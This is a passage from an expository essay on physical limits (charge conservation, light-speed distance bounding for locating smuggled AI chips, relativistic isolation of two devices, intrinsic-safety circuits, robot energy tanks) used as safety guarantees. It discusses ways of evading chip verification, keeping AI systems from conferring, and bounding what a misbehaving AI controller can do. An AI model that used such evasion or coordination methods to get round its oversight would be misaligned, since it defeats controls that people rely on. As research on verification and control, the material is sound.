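$$\nabla\cdot\mathbf{E} = \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon_0}, \qquad \nabla\times\mathbf{B} = \mu_0\mathbf{J} + \mu_0\varepsilon_0\frac{\partial\mathbf{E}}{\partial t}$$

Here $\mathbf{E}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ are the electric and magnetic fields, $\rho$ is now the density of charge, $\mathbf{J}$ is the electric current, and $\varepsilon_0$ and $\mu_0$ are constants. The expression $\nabla\times\mathbf{B}$ measures how the magnetic field circulates, and the divergence of a circulation is always zero. Taking the divergence of the second equation, and using the first to replace $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{E}$, gives

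$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot\mathbf{J} = 0$$

This is the local balance equation, with charge in place of energy. It holds regardless of what the charged matter is or which other forces act on it. Hilbert and Noether might have called it an improper law, since it is an identity, but it still rules out any solution of Maxwell's equations in which a charge simply disappears.

The same result follows from gauge symmetry. One can describe the electric and magnetic fields by a potential $A_\mu$. The laws stay the same if one adds $\partial_\mu\lambda$ to the potential, where $\lambda$ is any function of place and time, and adjusts the phase of each charged field to match. The current $J^\mu$ measures how the action for matter responds to a change in the potential. Along the actual motion, changing the matter fields makes no first-order difference to the action, so the change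 in the potential must make none either:

$$0 = -\int J^\mu\,\partial_\mu\lambda\;d^4x = \int \lambda\,\partial_\mu J^\mu\;d^4x$$

The second step integrates by parts, with $\lambda$ zero at the edges. Since $\lambda$ can otherwise be any function, $\partial_\mu J^\mu$ must be zero everywhere, which is the balance equation again.

Even the suppressed terms in the effective theory conserve electric charge, because every term must respect gauge symmetry, however large $d$ is. These terms need not conserve baryon number, so a heavy unknown particle could make protons decay, but the products would still have a total charge of $+1$.

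Experimenters test charge conservation by looking for electron decay. The electron is the lightest charged particle, so its decay products would have to be neutral, which would violate charge conservation. *A test of electric charge conservation with Borexino* (2015) describes a search for electrons decaying into a neutrino and a photon. The photon would have an energy of 256,000 electronvolts, half the electron's rest energy. The Borexino detector found no excess at that energy, which puts the electron's lifetime for this decay above $6.6\times10^{28}$ years, the strongest limit so far.

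An electron that turned into three neutrinos would leave only a gap in its atom. The atom would emit X-rays when another electron filled the gap. If the lost electron came from the innermost shell of germanium, the X-rays would have a total energy of 11,100 electronvolts. *Search for charge nonconservation and Pauli exclusion principle violation* (2022) reports that the Majorana Demonstrator saw no such signal, and sets a lower limit of $3.2\times10^{25}$ years on the electron's lifetime for this decay. *Test of electric charge conservation in dark matter direct detection experiment* (2025) applies the same idea to xenon, using data from XENONnT.

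The Borexino limit is about 360,000 times shorter than the best limit for the proton. Physicists trust charge conservation more because giving it up would mean changing electromagnetism itself. Suppose that the photon had a small mass $m_\gamma$. In suitable units, Maxwell's equations would gain a term $m_\gamma^2A^\nu$, and taking the divergence would give

$$\partial_\nu J^\nu = m_\gamma^2\,\partial_\nu A^\nu$$

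The right side need not be zero, so charge might not be conserved. *Search for charge nonconservation and Pauli exclusion principle violation* notes that physicists generally take the very small upper limits on the photon's mass as evidence that charge conservation is exact. It also mentions theories in which charge leaks into extra dimensions. Charge might then still be conserved in the larger space, even though an experiment in ours would find some missing.

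### Why gravity may forbid exact baryon number

The symmetry behind baryon number is global, which means that the phase of every quark field must change by the same amount everywhere. A gauge symmetry allows a different change at each point and comes with a force field, such as the electromagnetic field. Many physicists think that a theory combining gravity with quantum mechanics cannot have exact global symmetries.

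The oldest argument uses black holes, and *String Compactification, Effective Field Theory And Holography Swampland* (2025) illustrates it with baryon number. According to general relativity, an undisturbed black hole has only a mass, an electric charge and a rate of spin, so nothing outside it depends on how many baryons went in. If Hawking was right that black holes emit radiation, a black hole made of baryons will slowly turn into mostly particles with little or no mass, such as photons.

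A black hole with the mass of the sun could form from about $10^{57}$ baryons. At first it would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, far too cold to emit protons. It would become hot enough only after shrinking to about $10^{10}$ kilograms. By then it would have energy left for fewer than $10^{37}$ baryons, so nearly all the baryon number would have disappeared.

Baryon number could still be conserved if the black hole stopped shrinking and left a tiny remnant that kept it. But one can throw any number of baryons into a hole, so there would have to be infinitely many kinds of remnant with about the same small mass. In *Symmetries and Strings in Field Theory and Gravity* (2010), Tom Banks and Nathan Seiberg call the ban on global symmetries in quantum gravity a "folk-theorem". They admit that other arguments against such remnants depend on assumptions about what quantum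 gravity must be like, but point out that every well-understood construction of quantum gravity obeys the ban.

In *Symmetries in Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Harlow and Ooguri (2018) prove the ban on exact global symmetries within the AdS/CFT correspondence. This correspondence equates a theory of gravity in a certain kind of curved space with a theory without gravity on the space's boundary. If the gravity theory had an exact global symmetry, one could carry it out on the boundary in pieces, each acting on a small patch. But each patch describes only the part of the interior near it, so none of the pieces could affect a particle at the centre. This contradicts the assumption that the symmetry changes that particle.

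The argument does not exclude electric charge, because a charge has a field that reaches the boundary, where the patches can register it. For the same reason, a black hole's charge remains measurable from outside, and the hole can lose it only by emitting charged particles. Energy is similar because it is a source of gravity, so a distant observer can measure a black hole's mass.

Harlow and Ooguri considered a different kind of space from our own. According to *Gauge It or Break It* (Delgado, Englert and colleagues, 2026), nobody has yet proved the ban in general or found a counterexample. The ban seems likely to be right, though much of the evidence comes from string theory, which may not describe our world.

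The ban also barely constrains how fast baryon number changes. *The Swampland Conjectures* (2021) stresses that it applies only to exact symmetries, so an approximate symmetry can be arbitrarily close to exact. If gravity broke baryon number through a term with $d=6$, and $M$ were the energy at which quantum gravity becomes important, $1.2\times10^{19}$ GeV, the proton would last about $10^{45}$ years, too long for any planned detector to observe such decays.

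### What the limits allow

Charge conservation is the only one of these principles that looks like a constraint. Any extra force would have to conserve charge as long as electromagnetism kept its present form, just as general relativity requires any extra force to obey the local energy law. It is a coincidence that gravity, electromagnetism and the strong force all obey mirror symmetry, which the weak force violates. Baryon number conservation also seems to be a coincidence, because the heavy particles of a grand unified theory would violate it without changing anything else physicists have measured.

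A coincidence can still be useful to an engineer who knows how badly it might fail. If the clock's one-kilogram bob is made of steel, it contains about $2.8\times10^{26}$ protons and the same number of electrons. Dividing each lifetime limit by that number shows how often the bob could lose a particle:

| Decay | Lifetime is above (years) | In the bob, at most once every |
|---|---|---|
| Proton to positron and pion | $2.4\times10^{34}$ | 86 million years |
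| Proton to positron and invisible particle | $1.72\times10^{33}$ | 6 million years |
| Electron to photon and neutrino | $6.6\times10^{28}$ | 240 years |
| Electron to three neutrinos | $3.2\times10^{25}$ | 6 weeks |

In a 100,000-tonne data centre, at most about one proton a year could decay into a positron and a pion. That would release $1.5\times10^{-10}$ joules. An engineer can ignore such decays whether or not baryon number conservation is exact.

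A limit on proton decay covers only conditions like those of the experiment. Many grand unified theories also predict magnetic monopoles, heavy particles with a single magnetic pole, and in the 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan found that a monopole could make the protons it met decay quickly. Nobody has detected a monopole, but protons that last a long time in a tank of water could still decay quickly if they met one. The limit is therefore a hedged law, though the exception is a definite kind of interference that experimenters can look for.

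Beta decay violates mirror symmetry so strongly that a similar limit would not help there. The symmetry remains reliable for mechanical clocks because the weak force has almost no effect on gears and pendulums. A clockmaker can trust a mirror-image clock to keep the same time, unless the hands are driven by a device that counts electrons from aligned cobalt-60.

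## The speed of light as a proof of location and isolation

Physicists also expect every force, known or unknown, to obey a speed limit. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second in empty space, and as far as anyone knows, no signal can travel faster. A device that answers a question quickly enough must therefore be close to whoever asked it. Some US lawmakers want to use this fact to find smuggled AI chips. Cryptographers have used the same limit to ensure that two devices answer questions without communicating with each other.

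### Timing a reply

Stefan Brands and David Chaum described the basic method, called distance bounding, in 1993. A trusted server sends a device a fresh challenge, which is a long random number that nobody could have guessed beforehand. The device signs the number with a secret key and sends back the result. (A digital signature is a calculation that only someone with the key can do, but that others can check.) The server measures the time $t$ between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. The signal had to travel out and back in that time, so the distance $d$ to the device obeys

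$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light in empty space.

If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, light could have covered 1,800 kilometres there and back, so the device is at most 900 kilometres away. The challenge has to be fresh because a device that knew it in advance could send its answer early and seem closer than it is.

The server can ignore the time the device takes to compute the signature. Each millisecond of computation adds 150 kilometres to the limit, which makes the limit looser but still correct.

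Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If the signal went by fibre all the way, the 6-millisecond reply means the device is within about 600 kilometres. If part of the route was faster than fibre, such as a radio link, the device could be farther away, but the limit of 900 kilometres holds for any route.

A slow reply does not prove that a device is far away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the device could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, because the delay might come from a long route, a busy network or a device that waited before answering. A device can therefore seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem nearer, so anyone who wants to show that it is not in a forbidden place needs a reply fast enough to place it somewhere else.

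### Looking for smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers often buy the chips through a company in a third country, such as Malaysia, and send them on. By one estimate, they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though nobody knows how much smuggling has gone undetected.

The current proposals for tracking AI chips by timing go back to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In their design, trusted "landmark" servers at known locations exchange timed messages with each chip. A fast reply to one landmark shows that the chip is inside a circle around that landmark. If several landmarks get fast replies, the chip must be where their circles overlap.

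Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from it in 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres of Singapore. That area includes all of peninsular Malaysia and parts of Indonesia and Thailand, so the reply does not prove which country the chip is in. But the nearest part of China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to go there and back, so the chip cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

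Brass and Aarne distinguish the narrow task of showing that a chip is outside a restricted country from the harder one of finding a chip that could be anywhere. They think the narrow task is worth starting on as soon as possible. They estimate that timing methods are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. GPS is much more accurate, but its signals are easy to fake and may not reach the inside of a data centre.

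If a chip stops replying quickly, regulators have a reason to investigate, but not proof of smuggling. Deliberately slowing a chip's replies would only widen the area where it might be, perhaps to the whole globe, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that this would itself look suspicious. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators could also watch for a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time, which could mean that the chip has moved or just that its data centre has changed its network connection.

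The costs are modest compared with the price of the chips. Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Much of the difference may depend on how much of the world the landmarks cover and whether their operators can rent existing servers. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented servers.

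### What the 2026 study found

In October 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of ways to check where chips are. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies, which the study calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and other ways of locating chips all fell short on security, and some had other faults.

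The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. The result therefore does not depend on one particular choice of numbers, although all the scenarios could share a mistaken assumption. Feldgoise also said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost and risk would deter. The team recommends keeping inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious chips.

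Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a CSET estimate that timed replies can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. A signal travels 20 miles over fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small delays matter. Timing also cannot show who is using a chip. If a company in China rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, timing will still correctly place the chip in Malaysia.

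### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as free, open-source software that monitors a customer's chips and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that it uses server data and communication delays to assess where the chips are.

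On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool for companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips ("neoclouds"), but it gave no starting date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved into China in two years. The chips regulators most want to find are also the most likely to be missing, since their owners have no reason to install the tool.

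The Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. One House sponsor, Bill Foster, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

In July 2025, industry trade groups asked Congress to fully review technical feasibility before passing any law. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this account,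 which comes from MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. His account is still plausible, because the demonstration on H100 chips had already shown that the basic method works. The association may have a better case that such a system would be difficult to run for every exported chip.

The defence bill has not quite settled the matter. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that the final text was still to come, perhaps within days.

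Even if the act passes, it may not lead to timed replies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which lists several acceptable mechanisms, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, and gives the Commerce Department a year to choose among them. Rehman worries that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the chips beforehand. Inventory software also failed CSET's security test, so the department could comply by choosing a method that gives little protection against a determined smuggler. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence check before an advanced chip could connect.

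### What the timing leaves to trust

The limit $d \le ct/2$ applies to whatever answered the challenge. A guarantee about a particular chip also requires bridging assumptions, which are premises about the device and the servers that do not follow from physics.

One assumption is that the reply came from that chip and that nobody has copied its key. Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where removing it would take highly specialised tools. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is small and hard to remove. But a government or a large smuggling ring might think the effort worthwhile. Tee and Happel warn in their 2026 paper, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key.

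One proposal is to identify each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, this method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. This is promising, but a small test cannot show how the method would perform on a large fleet. If any two chips had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing a fingerprint, a test with ten chips would probably find no matches, but in a fleet of 100,000, each chip would match about a hundred others.

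The key also matters because timing alone cannot verify a device's position if other devices cooperate to deceive the servers, as Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky proved in 2009. Their theorem covers devices that can all produce the same answers, so it does not apply while only one chip holds the key. If the key is unique, every fast reply shows that this chip is inside the circle.

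The operators of landmark servers also have to be honest and know where their servers are. If somebody moved the Singapore landmark to Hainan without telling anyone, a chip in southern China could easily pass the test. A dishonest operator could also report a time that nobody measured. Regulators can reduce these risks by using several landmarks under different owners, but they have to check the landmarks by ordinary means, such as audits and locked doors. With reliable landmarks, the speed of light limits how far the chip can be from each one, and nobody has to map the networks in between.

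### Keeping two devices from consulting

The same speed limit can keep two devices isolated from each other for a short time. If they are a distance $d$ apart, nothing that happens at one can affect the other until at least

$$t = \frac{d}{c}$$

has passed. Police use a cruder version of this when they question two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may have agreed on a story beforehand, but neither can adjust it to the questions that the other is being asked.

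Pouriya Alikhani and colleagues applied this in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2021). Their experiment let someone prove that they knew how to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, without revealing the colouring. Finding such a colouring can be extremely hard.

The claimant has two devices, each next to its own questioner. Before each round, the devices jointly number the colours 0, 1 and 2 at random. They also split each point's number into two random parts that add up to it, ignoring multiples of three, so a 2 might become 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Each questioner then picks two linked points and asks for one part of each point's number.

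Sometimes both questioners pick the same two points and ask for opposite parts, so they can add the parts together and check that the colours differ. At other times they ask for the same parts and check that the two devices agree. The devices shuffle the colours every round, so the questioners learn that two linked points had different colours without learning which colours the claimant originally gave them.

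If the two devices could talk to each other, they could pass without knowing any valid colouring, by sharing their questions and inventing matching answers. If they cannot talk, each must follow a plan that it made before hearing the other's question. When no valid colouring exists, every such plan fails on some questions, and repeated rounds will expose it. If each round had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the plan, the devices would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 100,000 rounds.

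Alikhani and colleagues ran the test with the two sides 60 metres apart and again at 400 metres or more. Light needs 200 nanoseconds to cross 60 metres and 1.3 microseconds to cross 400. A device that replies within that time cannot have used the question asked on the other side. The whole proof took about one second with ordinary commercial equipment.

This guarantee needs fewer assumptions about the devices than the one for chips. If an answer reaches the first questioner before light from the second questioner could have arrived, the second question cannot have influenced it, wherever the devices are and whatever is inside them. The questioners only need to know their own positions and times and keep their questions secret until they ask them.

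The proof assumes that the devices do not share linked particles. Measurements on such particles can agree more often than any plan made in advance would allow, even when the particles are far apart. Nobody can use this to send a message, so it does not break the speed limit, but it might help two devices cheat. Claude Crépeau and colleagues, who designed the test in 2019, dealt with this by adding a third device.

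Isolation by distance is also brief. Two machines on earth are at most about 12,700 kilometres apart in a straight line, which light covers in about 42 milliseconds, so they can't be isolated in this way for longer than that. A computer on the moon would be isolated from us for about 1.3 seconds. Distance can therefore stop two AI systems from conferring on a question they have to answer immediately, but not from coordinating over an afternoon. It also doesn't stop two copies of the same system from giving the same answer, since they may reason alike.

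### Is the limit exact?

All these guarantees would weaken if something could travel faster than light. The main reason to think that nothing can comes from special relativity, in which the laws are the same for all observers who move steadily relative to one another. Suppose a signal travels at a speed $u$ and takes a time $\Delta t$ to arrive. An observer who moves in the same direction at a speed $v$, slower than light, would measure the time between sending and arrival as

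$$\Delta t' = \frac{\Delta t\,(1 - uv/c^2)}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

If the signal's speed $u$ is less than $c$, every observer finds that it arrives after it was sent. But if the signal travelled at twice the speed of light, an observer moving at more than half the speed of light would find that it arrived before it was sent. If the laws are the same for every observer, somebody could use two such signals to get a reply before asking the question.

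This reasoning covers any force, including undiscovered ones, so the speed limit looks like a constraint. But it depends on the symmetry and the premise that effects never come before their causes. If an unknown force broke the symmetry by singling out one observer, it could carry signals faster than light without paradox.

In September 2011, physicists had to consider seriously whether neutrinos could travel faster than light. The OPERA experiment, in the laboratory under Gran Sasso in Italy, had been detecting neutrinos that came through the earth from CERN, near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. Light would cover that distance in 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 61 nanoseconds sooner than light would, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds, which would mean they travelled faster than light by one part in 40,000.

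There was already evidence against this. In 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the earth a few hours before its light, which takes longer to escape from the star. At the speed OPERA had measured, they would have come about four years early. Those neutrinos had much less energy than the ones from CERN, though, so perhaps only energetic neutrinos were faster than light. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow soon pointed out that neutrinos that outran light should lose energy on the way by producing pairs of electrons and positrons, and a neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, saw no sign of such losses.

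The OPERA team then found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver was not fully screwed in. This had shifted the measurement by about 73 nanoseconds, and a clock running at slightly the wrong rate had partly offset the error. After corrections, the neutrinos arrived within about 10 nanoseconds of when light would have. ICARUS timed them independently and got the same result.

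Later tests are far stricter. In 2023 an underwater detector in the Mediterranean, KM3NeT, recorded a neutrino with an energy of about 220 million GeV, more than ten million times that of a typical neutrino in the OPERA beam. A neutrino travelling faster than light should have lost most of that energy on its way. The KM3NeT team calculated in 2025, from the neutrino's arrival, that if it exceeded the speed of light at all, it did so by at most two parts in $10^{22}$. This limit depends on Cohen and Glashow's reasoning about how quickly faster-than-light neutrinos would lose energy.

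The Chinese observatory LHAASO has also found no sign that light's speed depends on its energy, although some theories of quantum gravity predict a slight dependence. It studied very energetic gamma rays that had travelled for about two billion years from an explosion in a distant galaxy. If the difference in speed is proportional to energy, the 2024 results imply that it is less than one part in $10^{17}$ for a photon of 1,000 GeV. The photons in a fibre-optic cable have about a trillion times less energy, so the limit for them would be about a trillion times smaller.

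None of these tests covers undiscovered forces. But a chip's reply travels as light or electricity, and a smuggler has no other way to send one quickly. Even if OPERA's result had been correct and smugglers could send replies by neutrino, the 900-kilometre circle around Singapore would have grown by only 22 metres.

Faulty equipment is a more realistic worry, and it threatens proofs of isolation more than proofs of location. A landmark server times a chip's reply with a single clock. If that clock runs fast or slow by one part in 100,000, the error over 6 milliseconds is 60 nanoseconds, or 9 metres of distance. To isolate two devices, the questioners need two clocks that agree. A fault like OPERA's loose cable would use up more than a third of the 200 nanoseconds available at 60 metres.

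## Energy limits on circuits, robots and computers

In a coal mine, a spark from an electrical sensor can ignite methane, and nobody can list every way a sensor might spark. But a spark cannot release more energy than its circuit supplies, so engineers build circuits that hold and deliver too little energy to ignite the gas, a method called intrinsic safety. The international standard for this method is IEC 60079-11. Countries publish it as a national standard, for example the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2024) and BSI's *Explosive atmospheres* (2024). Engineers use similar limits to protect people from robots, and some researchers hope to check how much computing a data centre does by measuring its electricity use and heat.

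### Sparks in explosive gas

A capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, holds an energy of

$$E = \tfrac12 CV^2$$

where $C$ is its capacitance and $V$ the voltage across it. One microfarad at 24 volts, a common voltage in factories, holds 0.288 millijoules. That is about a two-hundredth of what the clock's bob needs to reach the side of its case. In the most favourable conditions, methane in air ignites at about 0.3 millijoules and hydrogen at about 0.017. The capacitor therefore falls just short for methane but holds 17 times what hydrogen needs.

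The standard leads to the same verdict, because it permits this capacitor in a methane mine and forbids it near hydrogen. But its limits are not simply the ignition energies. At 24 volts, and with the usual safety margin, they are:

| Gas | Ignition energy (millijoules) | Largest capacitor (microfarads) | Energy it holds (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 0.3 | 5.25 | 1.5 |
| Hydrogen | 0.017 | 0.125 | 0.036 |

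Both capacitors hold more than the ignition energy. Laboratories measure that energy with a spark across a gap of the width that ignites the gas most easily. A 24-volt circuit sparks only as two pieces of metal touch or separate, and the metal absorbs much of the heat. The permitted values therefore come from many tests on circuits of this kind. In the test apparatus, tungsten wires sweep across a slotted cadmium disc in a chamber of explosive gas, repeatedly making and breaking the circuit. The safety margin is a factor of 1.5 in voltage, and so 2.25 in energy.

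Energy conservation limits what a spark can release, but only experiments can show how much energy ignites a gas, and they do not reveal a sharp threshold. Bane and Shepherd (2009) explain in *Statistical Analysis of Electrostatic Spark Ignition* that treating ignition as probabilistic fits the test data better than assuming a fixed minimum energy. For some power supplies, the standard therefore limits the chance of ignition to less than about one in 860,000 sparks. A circuit that satisfies the published tables may still ignite the gas in the test apparatus, whose sensitivity varies.

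### Which failures count

If a fault raised the voltage across the capacitor from 24 to 36 volts, the capacitor would store 0.648 millijoules, more than twice methane's ignition energy. A useful limit therefore has to hold when components fail, and the standard specifies which failures a designer must consider.

A countable fault is the failure of a component that meets the standard's construction rules. For instance, the component must normally run at no more than two-thirds of its rated voltage, current and power. If a component breaks these rules, its failure is a non-countable fault, and the designer must assume that any number of such faults happen together in the worst combination. The trade association AEMT (2026) explains how the three levels of protection differ:

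- Level "ia" equipment stays safe with two countable faults. It is for places where explosive gas is present continuously or for long periods, such as the inside of a storage tank.
- Level "ib" equipment stays safe with one.
- Level "ic" equipment is safe in normal operation.

An earlier edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2008), calls a component "infallible" against a fault if the fault is too improbable to take into account. A designer who uses an approved type of resistor, for example, must allow for the resistor breaking but not for it short-circuiting. This judgement matters because a resistor may be all that limits the current. The designer must also allow for any voltage up to a stated maximum, such as 250 volts, on wires from the safe area, but not for brief surges above it.

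At levels "ia" and "ib", designers cannot rely on software. They must assume that a microprocessor can fail at any time, with any combination of its pins shorted together or disconnected, however rare such failures are. Bad commands from an AI model running on that microprocessor would be no more dangerous than such a failure, so the circuit should still be unable to ignite the gas.

The standard seems to have one gap, because it treats every fault as static. Once a designer assumes a short circuit, it stays a short circuit throughout the analysis. This does not cover a program that keeps switching pins on and off to pump a capacitor up to a higher voltage. Such switching is unlikely to happen by accident, but an adversary might do it deliberately.

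Intrinsic safety works for sensors because they need very little energy. AEMT points out that nobody uses it to protect large motors, which need far too much power.

### Passive robots

Robots do have powerful motors, so engineers control how much energy the motors can add. The basic idea is passivity. A machine is passive if it can never give out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has received since. If $E$ is its stored energy, which cannot be negative, and $P_{\text{in}}$ is the net power that reaches it from outside, then

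$$E(t) \le E(0) + \int_0^t P_{\text{in}}\,dt'$$

This is the balance equation, written as an inequality because friction may remove some of the energy. The pendulum clock is passive if we count the 29 joules in its raised weight as stored energy.

Suppose that two passive machines, $A$ and $B$, touch each other and nothing else. Any power that enters $A$ through the contact leaves $B$, so those terms cancel when one adds the two inequalities:

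$$E_A(t) + E_B(t) \le E_A(0) + E_B(0)$$

If $A$ starts with 2 joules and $B$ with 1, neither can ever hold more than 3. This is true however the machines work, as long as both are passive. The energy limit also restricts speed but not position, because a cart with 3 joules and low-friction wheels can roll slowly across a factory.

A robot with a power supply is not passive unless one counts everything the supply could ever deliver. Engineers can make it behave passively with an energy tank, which is an account that the control software keeps. The tank starts with a budget, and the software deducts the work that the motors do. If they push with a force $F$ while the arm moves at a velocity $v$, the remaining budget $T$ obeys

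$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -Fv$$

Once a robot has used its allotted energy, its motors may do no more work. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) describes a tank that then disconnects the controller. In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), the software instead calculates the force closest to the intended one that the remaining energy allows. Some tanks also regain energy that the robot loses to damping.

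### How much energy a person can take

The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 covers robots that share a workspace with people. In 2025 its content became part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The specification sets a maximum force for steady pressure, as when a robot traps somebody against a wall. For most parts of the body, it allows twice that force in a brief impact from which the person can recoil.

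The specification treats each part of the body as a spring. A spring of stiffness $k$ that pushes back with a force $F$ has absorbed an energy of

$$E = \frac{F^2}{2k}$$

so a limit on force also gives a limit on energy:

| Part of the body | Steady force (newtons) | Brief force (newtons) | Energy at the brief limit (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 2.4 |
| Thigh | 220 | 440 | 1.9 |
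| Chest | 140 | 280 | 1.6 |
| Hand | 140 | 280 | 0.5 |

The face has a steady limit of only 65 newtons and no allowance for impacts.

If a robot's moving parts and its tank hold no more than 1.6 joules between them, the robot cannot press on a still person's chest with more than 280 newtons, whatever its controller does. This conclusion requires the chest to be at least as soft as the specification assumes and the contact to be blunt, because a blade can injure with far less force. The specification limits pressure separately. The same 1.6 joules would be too much for a hand, which is three times as stiff as the chest, because the robot could press on it with about 490 newtons.

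Such a small budget leaves little for useful work. Lifting a one-kilogram part by half a metre takes 4.9 joules, three times the limit for the chest. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that with too little energy in the tank, the controller may disengage before the robot has finished its task, but with too much, parts of the robot can build up a dangerous amount of energy. A 20-joule tank could accelerate an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms to 3.2 metres per second.

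An energy tank does not change the robot's behaviour until the tank is empty. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* therefore calls the simplest version "a trick to formally prove passivity". *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022) adds that passivity is not necessary for safety, and asks why anyone should add a tank to a controller that is already safe. These criticisms seem right about tanks whose only purpose is to complete a proof. But a tank whose energy budget is based on an injury limit also prevents dangerous motions that an untested controller might produce.

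*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* stresses that engineers should limit a robot's power as well as its energy, because a robot can stay within its energy limit and still make a sudden, hazardous movement. People have time to move away if a motor delivers 1.6 joules over a second, but not if it delivers the same energy in a hundredth of a second.

### People and motors add energy

The proof about two machines fails if one of them is not passive, and people are not passive. If somebody shoves the robot's arm, their muscles supply energy that was in neither the arm nor the tank. The balance equation still holds, so the arm cannot gain more than the person gives it. But a person who pushes at 100 watts for two seconds supplies 200 joules, far more than the chest can take. Sometimes the robot can be made to absorb more energy than passivity requires. The contact then stays stable as long as this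 margin covers the energy the surroundings add, which somebody has to estimate.

The robot's own controller can add energy too. Many controllers pull an arm towards its target as though by a spring, whose stiffness $k$ the software can change during a task. At a distance $q$ from the target, this imaginary spring holds $\frac12kq^2$. If the software raises the stiffness from 500 to 2,000 newtons per metre while the arm is 5 centimetres away, the energy rises by

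$$\tfrac12(2000-500)(0.05)^2 = 1.9\ \text{joules}$$

which is more than the limit for the chest. The formula is the same as for the pendulum under drifting gravity, but here the motors supply the energy when the arm springs back.

*Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) describes another cause. If something blocks a robot following a path, its controller reacts to the growing error and may keep adding energy without limit. Engineers developed energy tanks to prevent this, and they succeed if the software works and the sensors measure force and speed correctly. A sensor that reads half the true speed would let the motors do twice the permitted work.

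### Limits outside the software

An energy tank is itself software, so it may not help if people distrust the software. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever state its software is in. It compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high and cannot be "convinced" or "tricked".

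Young's case for such limits starts from two difficulties with relying on rules or training. In a simplified model, checking whether an AI system has interpreted its instructions consistently is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Young also argues that no finite specification can fully capture an ambiguous concept such as harm. If $O$ stands for what is really harmful and $I$ for the specification, then the information they share is less than the total uncertainty about $O$:

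$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

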